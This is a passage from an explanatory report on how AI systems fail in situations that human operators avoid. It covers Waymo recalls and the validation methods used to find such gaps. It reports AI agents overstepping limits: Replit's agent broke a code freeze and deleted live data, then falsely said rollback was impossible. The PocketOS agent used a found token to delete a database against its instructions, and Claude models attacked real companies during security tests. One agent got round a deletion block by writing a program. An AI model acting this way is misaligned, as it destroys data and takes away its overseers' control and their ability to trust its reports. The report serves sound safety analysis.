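Human driving logs contain examples of drivers correctly passing closed ramps, and a replay test on those logs could catch a system that chose to enter one. But the logs have few examples of a car that is already past the cones and has to recognise that it is in a closed lane and find a safe way out. Waymo's remedy also addressed this situation, by making the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone and by allowing more help from remote staff.

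However, people sometimes drive into closed lanes too, and Waymo's filing includes no human rate for comparison. A simpler explanation is that Waymo's engineers may have had little experience with freeway closures, because the company had added freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only the year before.

The entries came in clusters, five on one day and seven on another, which fits Koopman's point that cars with the same software tend to fail together.

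#### More entries in the autumn

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars four days later. On 5 November, three of the cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. The department also pointed to an incident on another freeway, where a car had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

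Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction will last until the company corrects the problems.

On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall. It covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three came after Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

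One possible reason is that "closed lane" covers many situations. Roadworks differ in their cones, signs, lighting and the gaps between barriers, so a fix that works on the layouts seen in spring may fail on others. The category "database changes" in the maintenance example was too broad in the same way.

### Police directions and stopped school buses

The Waymo car that tried to pass the police had met a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers hold traffic back by driving slowly from side to side across all the lanes, perhaps while a colleague clears debris. The first time he met one, he was confused but slowed down and stayed behind. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked it.

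People do not avoid traffic breaks, so a large enough log of Californian driving will contain some. But drivers hardly ever try to overtake the police during one, so the log will contain almost no record of what happens when they do. This also breaks the overlap condition, because the action is almost entirely missing from the data even though the situation is present.

A further recall on 19 November has less to do with avoidance. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction, something briefly hid the officer from view, and the car was then in a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Human drivers go through police-controlled junctions whenever they come to them. But such junctions are uncommon, and software may find it harder than a person does to remember an instruction from somebody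 now out of sight. Either could explain the failure without any avoidance by human drivers.

By contrast, human drivers often break the rule that they must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 for the same violation. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again too early. The software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, and it began to classify the waiting car as obstructing the bus.

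The older software also had the feature for giving way to buses but did not make this mistake, so the update caused the fault. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the filing does not include the figures.

People meet school buses every day and handle them both well and badly, so a shortage of human examples is unlikely to have caused this failure. The failure still seems to have continued after the update. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it. A failure that returns after a fix, whether it involves buses or closed lanes, is therefore weak evidence of the human filter.

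### What Waymo changed

Waymo's remedies combined tighter operating limits, changes to maps and procedures, and new software.

| Recall | Operating limits | Maps and procedures | Software | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | None listed | None listed | Update, 5–17 November 2025 | More violations, and an NHTSA inquiry |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | No service in more kinds of weather and places | New maps | None in the interim remedy | Two cars stuck in San Francisco, 18 November |
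| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Freeway driving restricted during repairs | Better warning of planned works, more remote help | Update, 16–29 June | Eleven entries into closed lanes |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | No freeway driving | None reported | In development | None reported |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | None reported | None reported | Update complete by 6 November | None reported |

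Restricting service is the fastest response. Waymo limited its service on the day of the April flood, whereas NHTSA noted in May that the final remedy was still in development. Cars that stay off freeways altogether cannot enter closed freeway lanes, however well or badly their software handles them, but they also cannot make ordinary freeway trips. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second halt of the year in California.

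Maps and warnings of planned works are more selective. They let the company reroute a car before it has to recognise a sign or judge the depth of water. They cannot help with a lane that the police closed ten minutes ago or a street that has never flooded before, which the software still has to handle.

Weather limits and detours also keep driverless cars away from roads that a cautious driver would avoid by habit. The company has had to write these precautions as explicit rules, and it added some of them only after a car had entered a closed or flooded road.

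### A low crash rate and repeated entries

Waymo's cars drive nearly all their miles on ordinary streets, where they crash much less often than human drivers, so those miles largely determine the average crash rate. Entries into closed lanes are too few to change that rate much, and an entry doesn't affect it if nobody is hurt and no airbag goes off. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn entries.

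Entries into closed or flooded roads were too few to change Waymo's injury-crash rate much. The filings list 24 in 2026, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn. If each had injured somebody, Waymo's cars would have had about 207 injury crashes instead of 183 over the miles driven up to June, compared with about 1,024 at the human rate. The reduction reported on the safety page would fall from 82% to 80%. This calculation includes the autumn entries, although they happened after June.

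If all 24 injuries had been serious, the number of serious crashes would have risen from 3 to 27, compared with about 58 at the human rate, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 53%. A dangerous habit can therefore have little effect on an average over minor and serious injuries, even when it would greatly change the figure for serious injuries alone.

Eleven entries without a collision are also too few to show that closed lanes are harmless for these cars. If the entries were independent, they would rule out only collision rates above about 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. Three of them happened on the same day, so they were not fully independent and the evidence is weaker than that.

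The risk also falls on different people. The average crash rate matters most to passengers and others on ordinary streets, and for them the evidence in Waymo's favour is strong. Road workers in a closed zone are at risk mainly when a car drives into it, and a city-wide crash rate does not measure that danger. California's regulator cited the presence of workers and equipment in the closed zones as a reason for its restriction.

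### How driverless miles add to human records

A driverless fleet gradually collects data on situations that human drivers were careful to avoid. Waymo now has recordings of a car entering floodwater at reduced speed and of others on the wrong side of traffic cones. Its engineers can replay these events, vary them in simulation and test each new release on them. Hogan expects Waymo to progress this way, solving each odd situation "recall by recall" as its cars encounter it.

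Waymo had logged 170.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*. Waymo's safety page gives 262.7 million for the same four areas by June 2026, so more than a third of those miles were driven in six months.

The number of useful cases grows much more slowly. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of the deep floods they meet, Waymo would need about 300 encounters in a row without an entry. The company therefore needs to log every time a car detects deep water and stops, as well as every entry. It could also use those logs to calculate the entry rate, which the recall filing lacks.

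The remedies slow this process down. While the cars stay off freeways, they collect no data on closed freeway lanes, and service limits in storms keep them away from floods. The fleet's records then have gaps where the company has been cautious, just as records of human driving have gaps where drivers are cautious. Waymo has good reason to accept those gaps, because collecting the missing examples on the road would put road workers and passengers at risk.

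Other developers learn less from Waymo's experience than Waymo does. NHTSA's standing order requires reports of crashes above certain thresholds, so a car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything need not appear in the federal crash data. The public learned of these entries from recall filings, the state regulator, passengers and people who filmed the cars.

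## Incident reports on software agents: actions that permissions allowed and people seldom took

Recall filings describe robotaxi failures in a fairly standard form, but the evidence on software agents that damage live systems comes mainly from customers' posts and companies' blogs. Much of it concerns deleted data. These reports suggest that software systems permit some actions that staff know to avoid, much as drivers know to avoid flooded roads.

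Companies often give engineers wider access than their work requires. An engineer may be allowed to delete the live database but would not do so to fix a fault on the login page. Scripts would not do so either, because an engineer chose their commands beforehand. After some years, the logs may contain millions of commands and no deleted database, but only because nobody tried to delete one.

In driving, the main unknown in the sum for the overall failure rate, *Q* = Σ *a*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, is *q*, such as how often a car would fail on a flooded road that people avoid. For software agents, it is *a*, how often an agent will take a harmful action. A command to delete a live database nearly always works, so its *q* is close to 1, but the records don't show how often agents will give it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent does so once in 100,000 tasks. A company whose agents do a million tasks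 a year would then lose a database about ten times a year, even if its engineers had never lost one.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing should change, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent ran commands anyway and deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

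The agent already had the access it needed. In an announcement that PulseAugur reposted, Replit said its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV quotes, and called it "unacceptable".

Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him that he could not roll the database back. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which may be why it was wrong about the rollback.

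Replit then gave each app separate development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because if it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app applies the same change to the live one. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so preventing this kind of data loss still depends on the user's caution.

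The case fits the mechanism fairly well. A freeze works among engineers partly because they respect it, and apparently nothing in Replit's platform enforced this one. Masad responded by promising a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. But the evidence is incomplete, since The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. It also says that "production" overstates the status of a quickly built test project. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

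### PocketOS and a token with too much access

The best-attested case of 2026, described by both the customer and the provider, involved PocketOS, a maker of car rental software that kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and backups with a single request, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody asked for them.

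Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it. It found an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, on the user's computer and used it to send the deletion request. Railway's system carried out the request just as it would have for an engineer or an automated script. The token covered the whole account, although Railway also offers narrower ones. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make it obvious which to pick.

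Anyone who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly to the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. The API therefore relied on the judgement of whoever wrote the script.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post saved on Readwise that Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI behaves. Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which has a fixed set of tools and must submit deletions for review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they could not have shown what a different agent would do with a direct request.

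Crane at first believed that his most recent recoverable backup was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered all the data. It now delays all API deletions and the deletion of backups by 48 hours, and plans to make its tokens' access levels clearer.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the copy of a system that engineers use for tests. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows the difference between staging and production even when the API treats them alike. Crane put more weight on the access design, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Both explanations are needed, because the token made the deletion possible, but an engineer with the same token would have had little reason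 to delete anything.

### A deletion that the owner approved

Human approval doesn't always supply the caution that an agent lacks. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described how he lost his database. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists what it controls in a "state" file. In early 2026, he asked the coding agent Claude Code to set up a second project from a new laptop. The agent advised him to keep the projects separate, but he wanted to save money by sharing some infrastructure between them.

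Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new items and leave the production system alone. He then copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. Terraform's list now included the production system. When the agent suggested deleting everything with one command, Grigorev agreed, unaware that the list had changed.

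The command deleted the live database and its nightly backups. Two and a half years of data could have been lost, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor. Amazon, which hosted the database, still had a hidden copy and took 24 hours to make it available. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, put the new project under a separate Terraform configuration and begun exporting nightly backups to storage that Terraform does not control.

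Grigorev does not blame the agent, but he says that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the command. This supports the idea that the agent lacked a habit human operators have, though people tend to overestimate how careful they would have been. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake Grigorev made on the new laptop. The agent had also turned the work into a series of proposals, each of which sounded reasonable to someone only half watching.

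### GitLab's engineer and the wrong server

Engineers also delete live databases, which is a problem for any explanation based on human caution. GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code, describes one such deletion in its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). After hours of heavy load, GitLab's secondary database stopped copying the primary, and the repair required an engineer to empty the secondary's data directory. At about 23:30, an engineer emptied the primary's directory by mistake. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone.

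The regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and nobody had noticed because the receiving mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier. It was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. This was more than Replit's or Railway's customers lost in the end.

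GitLab's main remedies were clearer labels showing which server an engineer is using, hourly copies of the data and regular recovery tests. It decided against blocking dangerous commands, since this would prevent only one of many ways to lose data. Grigorev reached a similar conclusion about agents from a story he had seen online, in which an agent blocked from using a deletion command wrote a short program to do the same thing. A block that works well with staff may not work with an agent, because the agent may treat it as a technical obstacle, while a person would probably take it as a warning.

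The GitLab engineer and the PocketOS agent both mistook one system for another. The engineer needed to delete something and only got the target wrong, whereas nobody had given the agent a reason to delete anything. That difference is the best evidence in these cases that the agent lacked a habit human operators have, but two incidents cannot show how common either kind of error is.

### Habits, mistakes and access

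Amazon disputes that AI caused a December 2025 disruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and Amazon made review by a second engineer mandatory only after the disruption.

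In its reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and wrote that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon is correct about what the role allowed, but its reply does not show how often an engineer with that role would have chosen to delete a working environment. The human filter depends on that frequency.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a September 2026 case in which a developer told Claude Code to test corrections on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 files it should have kept. This looks like an ordinary technical mistake, since a person's clean-up script could do the same. InternetUA's report relies on a Reddit post that is no longer available.

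| Case | Possible missing habit | Ordinary mistake | Access design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 | None; an engineer did it | Wrong server | Servers hard to tell apart |
| Replit, 2025 | Respecting a freeze | Unclear | One database for tests and live data |
| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Not deleting a working system; disputed | Misconfigured role | Operator's permissions, no second reviewer |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Checking what a command will delete | Owner approved it, unaware of the changed list | Tests and live system under one configuration |
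| PocketOS, 2026 | Not deleting data to fix an unrelated problem | Live data taken for test data | Account-wide token, immediate deletion |
| 48,000 files, 2026 | None apparent | Pointers taken for ordinary folders | Working files within reach of the clean-up |

Access design contributed to every case, and an engineer deciding what to repair after a deletion can reasonably treat it as an access problem without considering staff habits. Those habits matter when deciding whether to restrict access before anything has been deleted, because the access may have caused no trouble for years, and permissions are usually left unchanged when staff have a good record with them.

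### Claude models in security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved a similar assumption, that a system may use whatever it can reach. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

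A professional security tester normally agrees with the client which systems are in scope and asks before going beyond them. The tests' instructions did not define the scope. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because it was reachable from the exercise and its name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

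The incidents fit this pattern only partly. In the test, the models were told to attack something and given false information about where they were, which no ordinary employer does. Anthropic also found faults other than a missing habit. The models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to risk harm to complete the task. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after studying the incidents in more depth, it put more of the blame on the models.

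The incidents also showed that Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within its scope. People had designed Anthropic's exercises from scratch, so this gap in validation did not come from using records of cautious human operators.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected public reports in *The Agent Incident Registry*, partly to show which kinds of failure developers' tests leave out, which individual cases cannot show. They searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it. One person assigned or settled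 the labels and a second checked them all, but the second could see the first's decisions, so the check does not measure how often two people would independently agree.

In 92 of the records, including the Replit deletion, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those events harmed somebody. Kumar and colleagues compared the records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that pairs 17 ordinary tasks with 62 attacks. In every test, an attacker has hidden an instruction in material that the agent reads, so none covers an agent that does damage without an attacker. The tests cover three of the registry's twelve categories of deployment surface (the product or component involved): office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

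InjecAgent's developers built it to test attacks, so this limits its use but is not a design flaw. The comparison covers only one test set, and others, such as BLIND-ACT and AURA-Eval, do test agents without an attacker. Still, the comparison shows that an agent could pass all 1,054 tests without its developer learning anything about the kind of event that hit PocketOS. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so the company has an interest in showing such gaps.

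#### Why the registry cannot give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, and nobody reports those. If the 92 failures came from ten million agent tasks, the rate would be about one in 109,000. If they came from a billion, it would be about one in 11 million. The number of failures is also uncertain, because near misses and reversed deletions often go unreported, as do malfunctions that a backup caught. For the same reason, the fact that 87 of the 92 reported failures were harmful does not mean that 95% of all such failures are.

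The way events reach the public can also create false patterns. Among the registry's records of generative AI systems that took the action themselves, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about simple assistants. This gap is weak evidence against autonomy because most of the assistant records come from researchers who reported a weakness before it hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of disclosure types, the figures were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for simple assistants.

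A company that keeps its own logs can better estimate how often such incidents occur. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. If only some of those tests actually had internet access, the rate among connected tests would be higher. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no further cases as serious.

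The registry also cannot show how many failures involved a permission that staff had left unused, because it lists the agent's level of tool access as unknown in all 487 records. Brief reports can omit other relevant facts. The OECD monitor's two-sentence, AI-generated summary of the DataTalks.Club case omits that Grigorev approved the command. Reports with little detail continue to appear, such as Landymore (2026), *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, about the final cut of a Swedish reality programme.

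To test whether agents take dangerous permitted actions more often than engineers do, a researcher would need counts for both. GitLab chose to disclose its deletion, but other companies may have kept similar mistakes private. A cloud provider's logs might supply both counts, but only if they distinguish an agent from the person whose token it is using, and Railway's system handled the agent's request like any other.

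## Ways to find and test the missing situations

A validation team cannot weight, bound or simulate a situation it has not thought of, so its work starts with finding out what people avoid. It then has to test the system in those situations without hurting anyone, and release the system in a way that limits the harm from any situations the team missed.

### Interviews about work that people turn down

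An interviewer can ask people who do the job about particular occasions, such as the last time they refused a request, abandoned a task or did something by hand because they distrusted a tool. These questions probably work better than general ones. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge a specific piece of behaviour than to state the rule behind it. A company may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. An interviewer could therefore show engineers plans an agent has drafted and ask which ones they would stop. An engineer who would never think to mention the payroll server might object at once to a plan that restarts it during the month-end run.

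The team should check interview answers against records where it can. Older drivers in the LongROAD study drove much further than they said. Interviews work well for refusals, which people remember as decisions, but less well for early action, because a driver who slows down before a bend may not notice doing it.

### Near-miss reports

Near-miss reports record some early action because the person involved noticed the danger and wrote it down. Pilots, air traffic controllers and crew members can send voluntary, confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. One crew reported that, during an approach at 7,000 feet, they received a warning about the slats on the front edge of the wings. They declared an emergency, asked for fire trucks, worked through the checklist and landed. The maintenance log already held two entries about the same fault. A record of completed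 flights would show only that the plane landed. NASA has also studied how pilots keep flights safe, including early action that no incident report would mention.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to generate new hazards for analysts to consider. The analyst names an outcome, such as damage to the aircraft, and a language model proposes a combination of causes and a story that connects them. Each scenario comes with a plausibility score and links to the most similar real reports. To calculate the score, the method finds the share of the scenario's single causes that past reports have linked to the same outcome, does the same for pairs, triples and so on, and adds up the shares.

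Suppose a scenario combines icing with a failed flight computer. If past reports link each to emergency landings, but never both together, the scenario scores 2/2 + 0/1 = 1 out of a possible 2. If pilots had always refused to fly in icing, no report would mention it and the score would be 1/2 + 0/1 = 0.5. Hazards that pilots avoid therefore tend to score lowest. Mascia and colleagues say that the score reflects precedent, not probability, and they use "novel" hazard to mean a new combination of factors, not an unknown kind of failure. Their method suits that purpose, but a team looking for avoided situations should not discard low-scoring scenarios.

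### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts from what a system could do, so it can cover actions that no one has taken before. In a HAZOP study, for example, a team goes through the system part by part, using guidewords such as "more" or "late" to discuss how each part could deviate from the plan. Applying "more" to speed in a bend leads to Koopman's example of a driverless car in a tight curve.

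Mascia and colleagues object that such techniques depend on the team's experience and mostly guide analysts through hazards they already know or suspect. The objection is partly right. The guideword leads the team to consider a speed that no driver would choose, but only if someone has first listed speed in bends as something that can vary.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a hazard analysis technique called STPA to identify control actions that could be unsafe, then simulates a car at a T-junction in 12 scenarios that vary the width of the gap, the grip of the road and the car's speed. The planning program found a way to avoid a collision when the gap was wide and the speed moderate, but it could only reduce the impact when the gap was narrower than the car or the road was icy.

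The researchers then ran 1,880 simulations to map where a collision can no longer be avoided. A coarse grid of 25 runs put the critical time to collision up to half a second off the value from a fine grid of 1,165 runs. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about seven metres in that time. A few staged tests can therefore show that a danger exists without showing accurately where it begins.

### Inferring an unstated rule from a missing action

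The records themselves contain clues to what people avoid, if the team can say what people would have done without any restriction. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a method. They assume that people usually choose actions with a high reward, such as a short journey, but not always the best one. The probability of a course of action ξ with reward *R*(ξ) is then

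*P*(ξ) = *e*^*R*(ξ) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *e*^*R* over every possible course. Adding a rule removes some courses, which makes *Z* smaller and the remaining courses more probable. The method picks the rule that removes the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything that people actually did.

Suppose 20 requests to change a database arrive during its busiest hour. Engineers can make each change immediately or wait, and the reward is minus the cost of waiting. The costs and records in this example are invented.

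| When the engineer makes the change | Cost of waiting | Expected share | Expected out of 20 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 66.2% | 13.2 | 0 |
| After the peak | 1 | 24.4% | 4.9 | 15 |
| Overnight | 2 | 9.0% | 1.8 | 5 |
| At the weekend | 5 | 0.4% | 0.1 | 0 |

The records contain no immediate changes and no weekend changes, but only the lack of immediate changes is surprising. If no rule applied, the chance that none of the 20 changes would be immediate is 0.338²⁰, or about one in 2.7 billion, while the chance that none would happen at the weekend is 91%. A rule against immediate changes therefore makes the records about 2.7 billion times more probable, whereas a rule against weekend changes makes them only 9% more probable. The inferred rule is that engineers do not alter the database at its busiest hour. With that rule, the model predicts 14.4 changes after the peak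 and 5.3 overnight, close to the 15 and 5 in the records.

The method can also miss rules that people have little reason to break. Engineers might have a strict rule against weekend changes, but the records would look the same without it because hardly anyone would choose to wait until the weekend. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulated grid, where the method did not find a ban on a diagonal move that nobody would have wanted to make. An AI system with different preferences might make such a move often.

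The result depends on how accurate the assumed rewards are. If engineers spend the busiest hour in meetings, the reward for acting at once is lower than the value in the table, and the method would wrongly attribute their delay to a safety rule. Scobee and Sastry avoided this problem in a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the rewards from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method then found the obstacle from the volunteers' paths, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. A validation team will seldom have records of people working both with and without a danger.

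The method also requires that no recorded action breaks the rule, so it could not infer the rule if a tired engineer had made a single change at the busiest hour. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, address a related limitation by allowing for uncertain outcomes and estimating how much risk the operator tolerates. This better reflects real caution, since people avoid many actions that would usually turn out well.

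The team can use an inferred rule to decide where to look for missing situations. An engineer still has to explain the reason for the rule, and the team has to test whether the AI system would fail in those situations.

### Recording decisions not to act

An organisation can also start recording refusals as they happen. A useful entry would include the request, the rejected action, the reason and what the person did instead. Doctors could note which treatments they considered and rejected, and why, which would supply some of the reasons missing from the records used to develop the AI Clinician.

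The main benefit of logging all requests, including refused ones, is a count of how often each situation arises, which importance weighting and worst-case bounds both require. Suppose engineers log 10,000 requests and refuse 50 because they involve the busiest hour. If the agent would receive the same requests and accept them all, such tasks would make up about 0.5% of its work, with a 95% interval from 0.37% to 0.66%. The developer can then put the overall failure rate below about 0.7%, even if the agent fails all of those tasks. Without the log, the upper limit would be 100%.

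The log will miss requests that nobody makes because everyone knows they would be refused, and habits that people do not notice. Recording every refusal also takes effort that brings no immediate benefit to the person doing it. A team could reduce the burden by asking for full entries only on randomly chosen days.

### Simulation and crash reports

With a list of avoided situations, the team can stage some on a test track and build others in a simulator. Crash reports can supply some of the situations missing from cautious drivers' data, because the people who crash include careless drivers who got into situations that others avoid.

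Researchers discard many crash reports when building test cases from them. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, began with 2,295 crashes of automated cars reported to NHTSA. They dropped reports with a redacted description, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because the simulator could not easily reproduce movements such as reversing. This left 235 crashes, only nine of which happened at roadworks.

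Parashar and Fan sorted the reports into 20 groups and had a language model write one test for each. In 17 of the tests, the road type, vehicle movements and presence of roadworks all matched the group. Where a report said nothing useful about the crash, the model made up a realistic description, so some tests are based more on the model's invention than on any real event. The tests still showed that the simple driving program being tested often hit the cones at roadworks, although it kept a safe distance from vehicles ahead.

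Other projects also narrow the range of situations. *TRACE* (2026) discards reports that its software cannot reproduce well enough, and its benchmark keeps only crashes between two vehicles, so it would leave out a single car that drove into floodwater. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) samples 100 cases from a US database of 2,538 crashes and checks the simulated car against California's traffic rules. Those checks can catch a car running a red light but not a failure to take an unwritten precaution.

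#### Crash reports as precedents

A system can also consult crash reports while it drives. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) chose this approach in *The Case for Negative Data*, partly because they doubt that simulated crashes are realistic enough to support a safety claim. They tested GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, on 1,275 pairs of driving scenes and proposed actions, such as turning left, that people had already labelled. They asked it to label each action unsafe, safe, or reasonable, meaning safe and also what a sensible driver would probably do. In some versions of the test, the model also received descriptions of similar scenes from ordinary driving and from crash reports.

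| Precedents given to the model | Unsafe actions it recognised | Reasonable actions it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 24% |
| Ordinary driving | 68% | 27% |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 50% | 53% |

Crash reports made the model less overcautious, but it also missed more dangers. Patrikar and colleagues found that in many cases where the model called an unsafe action safe, no crash report closely matched the scene. They suspect that the model treated the lack of a match as weak evidence of safety, which would be the same mistake as trusting a clean operating record. They expect a larger collection of crash reports to reduce the problem. More reports should help with common kinds of crash, but not with situations that even careless drivers avoid.

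When the model also had to consider alternative actions and look up precedents for each, the share of unsafe actions it labeled reasonable fell from 36% to 24%. Patrikar and colleagues also suggest telling the model to think through what could go wrong whenever it finds no close precedent.

#### Making recorded scenes more dangerous

A team that has too few crashes can edit ordinary recordings. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a method that changes another vehicle's movements to threaten the car under test, and keeps scenes in which a crash is still avoidable. Two learned planning programs failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in the edited scenes than in the originals. In almost all the extra failures, the program was at fault for a collision with the threatening vehicle.

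The failure rate in such tests depends on how severe the researchers make them. In 64 scenes where the vehicle ahead brakes, one of the programs failed 13% of the time at the default severity and 42% at a higher one. The tests do not measure how often each scene occurs in real traffic, so neither figure is a crash rate for the road.

### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing combines dangerous scenes with importance weighting to estimate a crash rate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, first built a model of ordinary traffic from recorded human driving. They then trained a network to decide when one of the surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a sequence of traffic movements *x* in ordinary traffic, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test,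 each crash counts as *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a crash. The estimated crash rate from *n* tests is

(1/*n*) × Σ *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where the sum covers the tests that ended in a crash.

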